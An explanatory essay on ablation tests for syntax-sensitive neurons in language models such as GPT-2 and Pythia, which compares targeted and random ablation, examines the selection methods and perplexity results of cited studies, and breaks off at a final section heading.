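# Testing syntax-sensitive neurons by ablation: perplexity change against a random control

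## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its internal state consists of many thousands of numbers, each called the activation of a neuron. A neuron is syntax-sensitive if its activation differs systematically between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model may not use these neurons, so researchers use ablation to test whether it does. They switch the syntax-sensitive neurons off, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and compare this with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, ran this test on two models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and found that switching off the syntax-sensitive neurons worsened prediction far more than switching off the random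 ones.

The test is needed because a neuron can respond to grammaticality even when later layers do not use its response. Suppose one part of a model detects that a verb does not match its subject and passes this information along several routes. A neuron on a route that later layers do not use will still respond to the mismatch, and a researcher who only records activations cannot distinguish it from a neuron on which the prediction depends. Selectivity is a correlation between an activation and a property of the sentence. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and made the same distinction between methods. Probing, which usually trains a classifier to read a property from a model's activations, shows what information is present but typically does not show its causal role. To establish that role, researchers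 have to intervene on the components themselves.

Early experiments on image-recognition networks showed that a unit can respond strongly to one kind of input without mattering much to the network's performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it favoured one class of image, then held its activation at zero and recorded the harm. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and harm hardly correlated (0.095). In a larger network trained on a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) disputes the conclusion that selective units matter less. It reports that removing one unit may barely change overall accuracy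 but still reduce accuracy by more than 10% on particular classes, such as bedrooms when the unit detects beds. How important a unit appears therefore depends partly on what one measures after removing it.

A study of language models gives similar reason for caution. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, selected units by contrasting two kinds of input, such as hard and easy arithmetic. Switching off the top 1% did not lower accuracy significantly more than switching off random units, and on one set of mathematics problems, switching off the least active units lowered accuracy the most.

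### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "The author", a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement gives "laughs" a higher probability than "laugh". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Perplexity summarizes the same probabilities in one number, which rises as the model predicts the text worse.

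Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so the vector at "laughs" can reflect the noun "author". The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider inner layer, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result to the original width. The layer adds the output of both parts to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

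A neuron, or unit, is one scalar activation in the network, but the literature uses the word for two different things. An MLP neuron is one entry of the wide inner layer of a feed-forward block, and a hidden dimension is one coordinate of the vector that a layer passes to the next. Switching off an MLP neuron removes one contribution to that vector, whereas switching off a hidden dimension removes everything that all the layers so far have written at that coordinate.

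The number of neurons also depends on which units a paper counts. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) counts hidden dimensions, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of them. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) counts MLP neurons, and its model, also with 32 layers, has 14,336 × 32 = 458,752. So "one per cent of the neurons" can mean about 1,300 hidden dimensions or about 4,600 MLP neurons.

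Duan and colleagues seem to have ablated dimensions of the model's hidden representation rather than entries in its inner MLP layers. Their definition is ambiguous, because the same sentence describes a neuron as a scalar activation in the MLP and as a dimension of the hidden representation. But they count 9,216 neurons in GPT-2, which matches the small version's 12 layers multiplied by its 768 hidden dimensions. Counting the 3,072 entries in each inner MLP layer would have given 36,864.

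Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed or uninformative value while the model runs. Duan and colleagues use zero. Ablation doesn't change the model's learned weights, so the model returns to its original behavior as soon as the replacement stops. During ablation, every later layer computes with the altered value, and if any of them relied on the neuron, the output probabilities change.

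### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

To find neurons that respond to grammar, researchers need minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ only in the feature under test. Duan and colleagues give the example "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly", which have the same length and topic and differ only in the verb ending. From a single pair, researchers can't tell whether a neuron responds to the grammatical error or just to the missing *s*. To distinguish the two, they need many pairs, including some where the form without *s* is correct, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla".

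That last sentence comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a collection of English minimal pairs that most work in this area uses. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each set testing one grammatical contrast, grouped into 12 categories (Duan and colleagues count 13). Some contrasts concern word form, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself". Others concern sentence structure, such as "Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?". A script generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Twenty English speakers judged a sample of five pairs from each set, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases.

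BLiMP is normally used to test a model's behaviour. The model scores a point whenever it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. The ablation test instead uses BLiMP's contrasts between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to identify the neurons, and its sentences to measure the damage from ablating them.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences with low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that odd sentences occur ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but answer that both members of a pair are then equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This answer works for choosing the neurons, which relies on comparisons within a pair. It applies less well to perplexity on the grammatical sentences alone,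 which also depends on how odd those sentences are.

### The procedure and its decision rule

With these terms in place, the test runs as follows.

1. Run the intact model on minimal pairs and record the activation of every neuron for both sentences of each pair.
2. Select the neurons whose activations separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical sentences, by a stated criterion.
3. Ablate the selected neurons (the targeted ablation) and measure how far perplexity rises above its level in the intact model.
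4. Restore them, ablate an equal number of randomly drawn neurons in the same way (the random control), and measure the rise on the same sentences.
5. Compare the two rises.

The decision rule of Duan and colleagues is that the selected neurons count as functionally relevant if ablating them raises perplexity more than ablating equally many random ones:

PPL(targeted) − PPL(intact) > PPL(random) − PPL(intact)

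Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 40, the targeted ablation raises it to 90, and the random control raises it to 45. The rises are 50 and 5, so the neurons pass. The intact value cancels out of the inequality, but a reader needs it to see whether the random ablation did any harm. The rule sets no minimum gap between the two rises.

The test includes a random control because removing any part of a trained network may do some harm. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, measured this harm in seven models, using accuracy on BLiMP instead of perplexity. Ablating the 1% of hidden dimensions most responsive to a grammatical contrast lowered accuracy on that contrast by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. Without the control, one would attribute the entire 7.61% drop to the choice of dimensions.

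In other cases, the control shows that an apparent success is not specific to the selected units. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating syntactically selected hidden states lowered BLiMP accuracy almost exactly as much as ablating random ones. Inside the attention and MLP blocks, however, ablating selected units lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units.

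### Origins in lesion studies

The reasoning behind ablation comes from neurology. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke inferred the functions of brain areas from what patients could no longer do after damage to them. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied patient H.M., who could not form new memories after surgeons had removed most of his hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) say the main strength of such studies is that they establish a causal link between a region and a behaviour. Brain imaging, which came to dominate the field in recent decades, is weaker on this point because it finds regions that take part in a function without necessarily being essential to it (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*).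 Ablating neurons in a language model is like studying a lesion, while recording which neurons respond to grammar is like imaging.

AlKhamissi and colleagues call their ablations lesion studies. In several models, they selected the units that responded more to sentences than to lists of non-words, removed the top 1%, and prompted each model with "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead removed the same number of random units, it correctly finished the sentence with "jumps over the lazy dog". The random ablation slightly affected Gemma-2B, the smallest model in the comparison, which wrote "the lazy lamb" instead of "the lazy dog".

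Ablation in a language model avoids some of the problems of studying brain lesions. A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplies, the patient may already have had deficits, and the brain partly reorganises afterwards. For these reasons, Genon and colleagues call lesion evidence quasi-experimental. In a language model, the researcher chooses the lesion, knows the model's state before it, and can test a different lesion on an identical copy. Both methods still face the problem of degeneracy, the neuroscientific term for different neural systems being able to produce the same behaviour. If a function survives a lesion, the damaged part may still have contributed to it.

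### Three claims under one phrase

"Functionally relevant" can refer to stronger or weaker claims. The weakest is that the model needs this set of neurons, meaning that it predicts text worse without them than without a typical random set of the same size. The decision rule tests this claim directly. Some of the harm may still come from the method. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting activations to zero can cause damage unrelated to the importance of the units.

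A stronger claim is that the model needs the set for syntax in particular. Duan and colleagues come close to it when they call their neurons "functionally necessary for accurate syntactic predictions". But perplexity rises whenever prediction gets worse. It would rise on "The author laughs loudly" whether the model had lost its vocabulary or subject-verb agreement. To support the claim, researchers have to show that ablation harms syntax more than other abilities. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) does this by adding a second control that raises perplexity as much as the targeted ablation, and by testing the ablated models on tasks unrelated to grammar.

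The remaining claim is that the model depends on each neuron in the set. This can be tested by ablating the neurons one at a time, as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) did with an older type of network, the LSTM. In an Italian model, removing one unit cut accuracy on a difficult kind of number agreement from 0.94 to 0.75. Other models may not have such units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single grammar-related unit had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, and attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread each feature over many units. A model can therefore depend on a set of neurons without depending on any single one. Ablating several hundred neurons together, as Duan and colleagues did in GPT-2, cannot distinguish that case from one in which only a few of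 them matter.

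## The original experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia

Duan and colleagues mainly wanted to know when, during training, a language model develops parts that specialise in syntax. To track this, they devised the Syntactic Sensitivity Index (SSI), which scores how consistently and distinctively a layer's activations separate the two sentences of a minimal pair. They used the ablation test to check this measure. They trained several small GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters each from random starting weights, and saved copies at intervals up to 2,048 million tokens of text. They also analysed training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released models.

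### Scoring a layer

The calculation starts from one minimal pair. Duan and colleagues run the model on both sentences and, at every layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each sentence. This gives one vector per sentence, which they scale to length 1. They then subtract one vector from the other:

Δh = h(grammatical) − h(ungrammatical)

GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so the two sentences have identical activations until the first token that differs. For "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly", Δh therefore comes from the verb and the word after it, apart from a small effect of the scaling.

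The next step compares the Δh vectors of different minimal pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a phenomenon p, such as ellipsis, at a layer l:

SSI(p, l) = Intra(p, l) − Inter(p, l)

Intra is the average cosine similarity between the Δh vectors of minimal pairs that test the same phenomenon. Inter is the average cosine similarity between those vectors and the Δh vectors of all other phenomena.

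Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and that two agreement pairs gave (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2) while a pair with a reflexive pronoun gave (−0.1, 0.3). The agreement vectors point in the same direction, so Intra is 1. They are at right angles to the reflexive vector, so Inter is 0, and the SSI for agreement is 1 − 0 = 1. If the layer responded in the same way to any grammatical error, the reflexive pair might also give (0.3, 0.1). Inter would then be 1 as well, and the SSI would drop to 0. A high SSI thus indicates a response specific to one phenomenon rather than to grammatical errors in general.

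Real values are far smaller than in this example. SSI rose by an average of 0.0208 between the untrained model and the end of training, a statistically significant increase. Classifiers trained on the same kind of activations did no better on the fully trained model than on the untrained one. Duan and colleagues conclude that SSI detects a change that such classifiers miss.

Checkpoints whose SSI was closer to its final value also had BLiMP accuracy closer to its final value. This is weak support for the measure, because both differences shrink to zero by the end of training, and almost anything a model learns gradually would show some correlation with accuracy.

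### Selecting individual neurons

SSI describes a whole layer, so Duan and colleagues needed a separate rule for individual neurons in the ablation. They take a neuron's entry in Δh for every minimal pair of a phenomenon and compute two scores. The first is the "average Pearson correlation" of the neuron's response across those pairs. The second is a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations this correlation is from a background formed from the other phenomena. A neuron counts as sensitive to the phenomenon if its correlation is in the top 25% and its z-score exceeds 2.

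The description of the correlation is unclear. A Pearson correlation compares two lists of numbers, such as the heights and weights of the same people. For each phenomenon, a neuron has one list, containing its Δh for each minimal pair, and the paper does not specify the second list.

The source that the paper cites for the rule suggests one possible answer. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, searched multilingual models for neurons that serve a single language. They, too, represented each text sample by a vector of length 1. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is a sum with one term per neuron, each term being the product of that neuron's two activations. The contribution of neuron k to the similarity within a language is therefore

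C(k) = Σ aᵢ(k) · aⱼ(k), summed over all pairs of samples i and j in that language.

Zeng and colleagues then converted each neuron's contribution to a z-score across languages and selected the neurons that scored above a threshold. They give 2 as an example threshold.

If Duan and colleagues did the same with Δh, their "correlation" measures whether a neuron shifts in the same direction every time. A neuron with differences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on three minimal pairs would score 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12, while one with 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 would score −0.04. This fits the stated aim of finding neurons that respond consistently, but it is only a conjecture. It matters for the ablation because a sum of products grows with the scale of the numbers, whereas a Pearson correlation ignores it. The top 25% would then favour neurons with large activations, possibly including outlier dimensions, whose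 removal can damage the whole model.

A z-score above 2 does not guarantee specialisation either. If neurons' scores differed between phenomena only by chance and followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of neurons would still have a z-score above 2 for any one phenomenon. In GPT-2 that would be about 210 neurons, before the 25% condition removed any.

### What the neuron counts imply

The rule selected an average of 467 neurons in GPT-2 (standard deviation 15) and 2,890 in Pythia-2.8B (standard deviation 1,052). These are probably averages over phenomena, since the rule produces one set for each. But Duan and colleagues describe the neurons as having high scores "across linguistic phenomena", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a neuron to stand out on one of them. It is therefore unclear whether they ablated a different set for each phenomenon or one set for all sentences.

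They describe the 467 neurons selected in GPT-2 as the top 5% of 9,216, and 467 is 5.07% of that total. As noted in the previous section, 9,216 matches the number of GPT-2's hidden dimensions, not its MLP neurons.

The Pythia figures contain an error. The paper gives 2,890 as 3.53% of 817,920 neurons, but it is 0.35% of that number. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers with 2,560 hidden dimensions each, or 81,920 in total, and 2,890 is 3.53% of that total. The printed total equals 32 × 25,560, so someone may have typed an extra 5 into the layer width. Counting neurons in the inner MLP layers, which are four times as wide as the hidden vector, would have given a total of 327,680 and a share of 0.88%.

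Pythia's count, like GPT-2's, is evidence that Duan and colleagues did not ablate MLP neurons in the usual sense. This is an inference from arithmetic, and it leaves two possibilities, because two vectors in each layer have a width that matches the counts. One is the output of the feed-forward block, after the block has compressed its inner layer and before the layer adds the result to the running vector. The other is the running vector itself.

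Their definition of a neuron is ambiguous, but it fits the block's output slightly better than the running vector because it mentions the MLP. Zeroing an entry of the block's output removes only that block's contribution, whereas zeroing the same entry of the running vector removes everything written there so far. The two options would therefore do very different amounts of damage, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

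### The result

Duan and colleagues measured how ablation changed perplexity on BLiMP's grammatical sentences. In GPT-2, the targeted ablation raised perplexity by 631 points on average, while the random ablation had what they call a negligible effect. For Pythia, they report a mean difference of 16,414 points, presumably between targeted and random ablation, but do not give the random increase separately. The differences were statistically significant in both models. Duan and colleagues conclude from them that the model needs the high-SSI neurons to predict syntax.

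The neurons in both models easily pass the test set by the experiment's decision rule, but the size of the rise in perplexity makes the conclusion about syntax harder to accept. Both models choose among roughly 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. Pythia's average rise of 16,414 is about a third of that. Some of the rise may come from a few sentences with very high perplexity, which can dominate the average.

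Perplexity depends little on a single grammatical contrast. Suppose an ablation removed only a model's knowledge of subject-verb agreement. Where the intact model gave "laughs" all the probability shared by "laughs" and "laugh", the ablated model would split it evenly between them, halving the probability of the correct verb. In a five-token sentence, this adds (ln 2)/5 ≈ 0.14 to the loss and multiplies perplexity by about 1.15. For perplexity to rise by 631 points this way, the intact model's perplexity would have to be above 4,200.

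GPT-2 has therefore almost certainly lost more than agreement. It may have lost broader syntactic knowledge, such as whether a noun or a verb should come next, which would raise perplexity far more than losing agreement alone. Or it may have lost abilities unrelated to grammar. An average over all of BLiMP cannot distinguish between these cases.

Zeng and colleagues had used a design that can separate some of them. They selected neurons for each of nine languages in BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model, then disabled one language's neurons at a time and measured perplexity on all nine. Disabling the Chinese neurons raised perplexity by 47% on Chinese text but only 4% to 7% on the other languages. Disabling the Arabic neurons raised it by 309% on Arabic, but also by at least 47% on every other language. Disabling a random 10% of the model's neurons, more than in any of the selected sets, raised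 it by only 10% to 13%. The Arabic set would therefore pass a comparison with random neurons, even though disabling it damages the model broadly.

The same design would work with grammatical phenomena. Researchers could ablate the neurons selected for ellipsis and measure perplexity on the agreement sentences, or vice versa. Duan and colleagues report only one average per model, so their result is compatible with either the Chinese pattern or the Arabic one.

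### Details the paper leaves out

The methods section describes measurements on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but the text gives results only for the grammatical ones. Results for the ungrammatical sentences would have helped interpret the effect of the ablation. If it had removed the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect forms, perplexity should have risen more on the grammatical sentences than on their ungrammatical partners, because the model would no longer assign higher probability to the correct form. A similar rise on both would suggest general damage.

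The caption of the ablation results figure does not mention the ungrammatical sentences either. It describes "the neuron ablation result with 3 SD" without explaining what the three standard deviations refer to. They could be the length of the error bars, a cutoff for discarding extreme sentences, or a stricter z-score for selecting neurons than the 2 in the methods section. Discarding sentences seems unlikely, at least for the statistical test. It has 66,999 degrees of freedom, and a paired test has one fewer than the number of items, so it seems to have used all 67,000 grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

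The caption also refers to "original GPT-2", which suggests that the ablated model was the one OpenAI released in 2019 rather than one of the copies Duan and colleagues trained.

Three omissions affect the random control and the choice of test sentences:

- **The number of random draws.** The test seems to have used one random value per sentence, which could come from a single set of random neurons or from an average over many. With a single set, the negligible effect in GPT-2 might owe something to luck.
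- **The spread over layers.** SSI peaked at different depths for different phenomena: in lower layers for ellipsis, in middle layers for argument structure and in upper layers for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book" against "these book"). The selected neurons may therefore cluster in certain layers, whereas random neurons drawn from the whole model would spread evenly. In that case, part of the gap could reflect where the neurons are.
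- **A held-out split.** Duan and colleagues do not mention setting aside sentences for the test. If all 67,000 grammatical sentences entered it, the neurons probably faced the same sentences that had served to select them.

The missing split is probably the least serious of these. The selection did not use perplexity, and it drew on more than 1,000 minimal pairs per phenomenon, so chance features of individual sentences are unlikely to explain a 631-point gap. A random split of BLiMP would still put sentences from the same templates on both sides. To show that the neurons matter for a grammatical contrast in general, researchers would have to test them on sentences with a different construction and vocabulary.

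The paper does not state the intact perplexity in its text, so a reader cannot convert 631 points into a percentage or compare it with the percentages that Zeng and colleagues report. Readers could answer most of these questions from the code. In the May 2025 version, Duan and colleagues promise to release it, along with the models and training checkpoints, once the paper is accepted. Duan, the first author, lists a talk with the same title at the Annual Conference on Human Sentence Processing in March 2026.

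### Different training seeds, different neurons

Duan and colleagues also examined whether syntax-sensitive neurons appear in the same places when a model is trained again. They trained GPT-2 models on the same text with different seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random initial weights. The models' SSI values followed almost the same pattern across layers, with an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. These layer patterns became similar after about 16 million tokens of training. But on average, only 1.49% of the top-scoring neurons coincided between two seeds (standard deviation 1.98%).

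The 1.49% overlap is no more than one would expect by chance. Two random sets of 467 neurons out of 9,216 would share about 24 positions, which is 5.1% of either set or 2.6% of all the neurons in the two sets combined. The paper does not explain which of these percentages it uses or how many neurons it counts as top-scoring, so its figure may not be comparable with these. In any case, the overlap gives no sign that training favours particular positions.

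The position of a neuron is an arbitrary label. Suppose we swap hidden dimensions 5 and 300 throughout a trained model, in the vectors that represent the tokens, in every weight that reads from or writes to these dimensions, and in the final step that produces the probabilities. The model's predictions stay the same, but whatever was at position 5 is now at position 300. The same holds for the entries of an inner MLP layer. There is therefore no reason for the numbering to match between two training runs that start from different random weights.

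The low overlap cannot show that the models reach similar competence through "distinct internal circuits", which is how Duan and colleagues interpret it. Two models that were identical except for a random renumbering of their dimensions would also overlap only by chance, although their circuits would be the same. To compare circuits, one would have to match neurons by what they do, for example by running both models on the same sentences and pairing the neurons whose activations rise and fall together. For the ablation test, the low overlap means that a list of syntax-sensitive neurons is valid for one trained model only. Researchers who repeat the test on another model, even one that differs only in its seed, have to select the neurons again.

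## Choosing the neurons and switching them off

Repeating the test on a new model requires a rule for selecting neurons and a value to replace their activations. Duan and colleagues scored each neuron by comparing its response to minimal pairs with its response to other grammatical phenomena, then set the selected neurons' activations to zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used zero but took their selection rule from brain imaging, where researchers record activity under two conditions and keep the regions whose activity differs most.

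### Two ways to score a neuron

For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, Kryvosheieva and colleagues run a model on the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences and record every hidden dimension at the last token. They take the absolute value of each activation and compare the two groups of sentences with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

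Here m is a group's average absolute activation, s² is its variance and n is the number of sentences. They then rank the hidden dimensions across the whole model by t and keep the top 1%. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers of 2,560 dimensions, so they keep 870 of its 87,040 dimensions.

Suppose a neuron has absolute activations of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 on four grammatical sentences, and 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2 on their ungrammatical partners. The averages are 2.0 and 1.2, and both variances are about 0.027, so t = 0.8 / √(0.027/4 + 0.027/4) ≈ 6.9. A second neuron has activations of 0.5, 3.5, 1.0 and 3.0 on the grammatical sentences, and 0.2, 2.2, 0.4 and 2.0 on their partners. The averages are again 2.0 and 1.2, but the activations vary so much from sentence to sentence that t is only 0.9.

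Yet this neuron responds more strongly to the grammatical sentence in all four pairs. Welch's test does not detect this because it ignores which sentences are paired. A paired test on the four differences would give a t of 3.6. Duan and colleagues' method also starts from differences within pairs, so it can detect a small, consistent shift in a neuron whose activation depends mostly on topic or vocabulary.

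Taking absolute values also discards the sign of a hidden dimension's activation, which can distinguish the two groups. A dimension that was always near 2 on grammatical sentences and near −2 on ungrammatical ones would separate them perfectly, but its absolute activation would be the same for both and its t would be about 0. If "the greatest value of the t-statistic" means the highest signed value, the rule also leaves out dimensions that respond more strongly to one group, presumably the ungrammatical sentences.

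The two methods also treat shared units differently. The t-test is run on one contrast at a time, so a unit that responds to many kinds of error can enter the top 1% for each of them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a unit in Gemma that did so for 52 of the 67 contrasts, though no unit in any model did so for all 67. Sharing was most common in agreement. On average, pairs of contrasts testing determiner-noun agreement shared 68.91% of their units, and pairs testing subject-verb agreement shared 40.29%. The z-score of Duan and colleagues gives low scores to neurons that respond equally to several phenomena, so it suits a search for neurons that specialise in one. The t-test is better for finding the units a model needs to handle a contrast, since a unit needed for subject-verb agreement can also serve other kinds of agreement.

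### Which tokens to record

A neuron has one activation per token, and both methods reduce these to one number per sentence. Duan and colleagues average over all tokens (mean pooling), whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues use only the last token's activation (last-token pooling).

Mean pooling dilutes brief responses. If a neuron's activation is 2 higher at "laughs" than at "laugh" and the same everywhere else, the averages differ by 0.4 in a sentence of five tokens and by 0.1 in a sentence of twenty. A rise at the verb and an equal fall at the next word cancel out. The average also includes the word that differs, so a neuron can be selected merely because it responds to the letter *s* at the end of a verb.

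Last-token pooling misses any response that ends before the last token, even a strong one at the verb. But the last token of a BLiMP sentence is usually a full stop or question mark, the same for both sentences in a pair. Any difference in activation there must come from the earlier words, so the selected units carry some information about those words to the end of the sentence.

With a minimal pair of this kind, both methods can find only neurons that respond once the verb has appeared. The model computes the probability of "laughs" from its activations at "The" and "author", which are the same in both sentences. The activations at the last token affect only what the model predicts after the sentence has ended, so they are even further removed from the outcome.

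The ablation test assumes that neurons that respond to an error also help the model predict the correct form. A neuron that stores the subject's number could do both, by influencing the prediction at "author" and then responding to the mismatch at "laugh". Other neurons might respond to the mismatch without helping to predict the verb.

To select neurons by their activity before the verb, researchers can compare two sentence beginnings that require different verb forms. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* gives the example of "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Both are grammatical, but the first requires "are" and the second "is", and the activations already differ at "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb.

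### How stable the selected units are

Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied their rule to seven openly released models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. To check whether the rule would select the same units from different sentences, they split the 1,000 pairs for each contrast in half and made a separate selection on each half. Averaged over the models, the two selections shared between 62.99% and 95.45% of their units, depending on the contrast, compared with the 1% that two random selections would share.

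They also repeated the selection with meaningless labels, using only grammatical sentences and labeling half of them ungrammatical. The overlap fell to 1.03%. If the rule had picked units only because their activations were unusually large or variable, it would have picked many of the same ones regardless of the labels.

This control used 250 pairs in each half, compared with 500 in the main analysis, and smaller samples give less stable selections. But another analysis suggests that sample size accounts for little of the difference. When the real pairs were divided into five groups of 200, between 21.08% and 83.69% of the selected units appeared in all five selections. With the meaningless labels, the figure was 0.00%.

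A stable selection can still reflect something other than grammar. Relabelling removes every systematic difference between the two groups, including vocabulary, so the control cannot show which difference the units respond to. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore also replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. On average, 13.33% of the agreement units responded to these replacements. The overlap between different kinds of agreement was higher, at 15.26% to 23.17%, and the researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

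The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The 13.33% overlap is far above chance and higher than the 5.72% to 8.23% overlap between agreement contrasts and other grammatical contrasts. These figures are not fully comparable, because the vocabulary test mixed sentences from all of BLiMP, while each grammatical contrast had its own set. Still, some units that respond to agreement errors also seem to respond to unexpected words.

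The units also carried over, to a limited extent, to sentences from outside BLiMP. For subject-verb agreement and for questions and relative clauses with a missing element ("what did she buy"), the units selected on BLiMP overlapped with those selected on other collections significantly more than expected by chance. One of these collections had only 40 pairs, and the units selected on its two halves overlapped less with each other than those selected on the whole collection did with BLiMP's, so twenty pairs are too few for a reliable selection.

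The depth of the selected units partly agrees with what Duan and colleagues found. In a separate search over the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the units for ellipsis mostly in the first layers and those for determiner-noun agreement in the last. SSI showed the same pattern. For argument structure, such as whether a verb can take an object, SSI peaked in the middle layers, but most units selected by the t-test were near the first or last layer.

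### What happened when they removed the units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 500 pairs to select units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral lost 12.72. Four others lost between 3.92 and 5.54, and DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.76, with inconsistent effects across contrasts. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be 3.9 points.

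The outcome also depends on how many units are removed, as the average losses of accuracy show:

| Hidden dimensions set to zero | Selected (points) | Random (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing the selected 0.5% of units did more than five times as much harm as removing the same number at random. At 5%, it did only 1.2 times as much, because removing that many dimensions damages the model regardless of which ones are chosen.

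Duan and colleagues ablated about 5% of GPT-2's neurons and reported a negligible effect for the random ones. The contrast between the two studies may be due to their different models and measures. It could also be because Duan and colleagues set entries of each feed-forward block's output to zero rather than entries of the running vector, which removes much less information. The contrast is slight evidence for this second explanation, which their definition of a neuron already supported.

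Across the 67 contrasts, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant correlation between how consistently they identified the same units in the two halves of the data and how much accuracy fell when they removed those units (r = 0.164, p = 0.184).

Studies of other tasks and components also found that a component's response to a task does not reliably show whether the model uses it for that task. Besides their arithmetic units, Jamaa and colleagues selected belief units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the arithmetic units reduced performance on questions about characters' beliefs more than removing the belief units did. Poor selection may partly explain this result, because the contrast used only ten stories of each kind.

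Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied attention heads, which run in parallel and each bring in information from other tokens. Some heads reliably connect a verb to its subject. Intervening on these heads changed syntactic predictions significantly more than intervening on random heads, but only on one of his two measures. Timkey concludes that syntactic information can still reach the prediction by other routes when these heads are disrupted.

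### Why selection and testing need different sentences

A rule that keeps the top 1% of units by t-score will select units even if none of them responds to grammar. In a model with 87,040 hidden dimensions whose t-scores varied only by chance, about 870 would score above 2.3. These would all look syntax-sensitive on the sentences used to select them, but their average score on new sentences would be close to zero.

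Neurons selected because of chance patterns in the sample can also distort the ablation results. Suppose a researcher selects neurons using 20 agreement pairs, and the correct verb happens to end in *s* in 14 of them. A neuron that promotes verbs ending in *s*, whatever the subject, is then more active on the grammatical sentences than on the ungrammatical ones and may be selected. Removing it makes the model less likely to choose forms with *s*, so accuracy on these pairs falls and the ablation appears to have impaired agreement. On a new sample where the correct verb ends in *s* in only 6 of 20 pairs, removing the same neuron might raise accuracy.

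Testing on separate sentences exposes this kind of error. But both halves of a BLiMP set share their templates, so if *s* marked the correct verb in 70% of the whole set, the split would not reveal the bias. Kryvosheieva and colleagues could have checked for it by measuring the damage on one of the other collections, but they report ablation results only for BLiMP.

When researchers use results to make a choice, such as keeping whichever of several thresholds or pooling methods raises perplexity most, they should measure the final result on sentences they did not use to make that choice.

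### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

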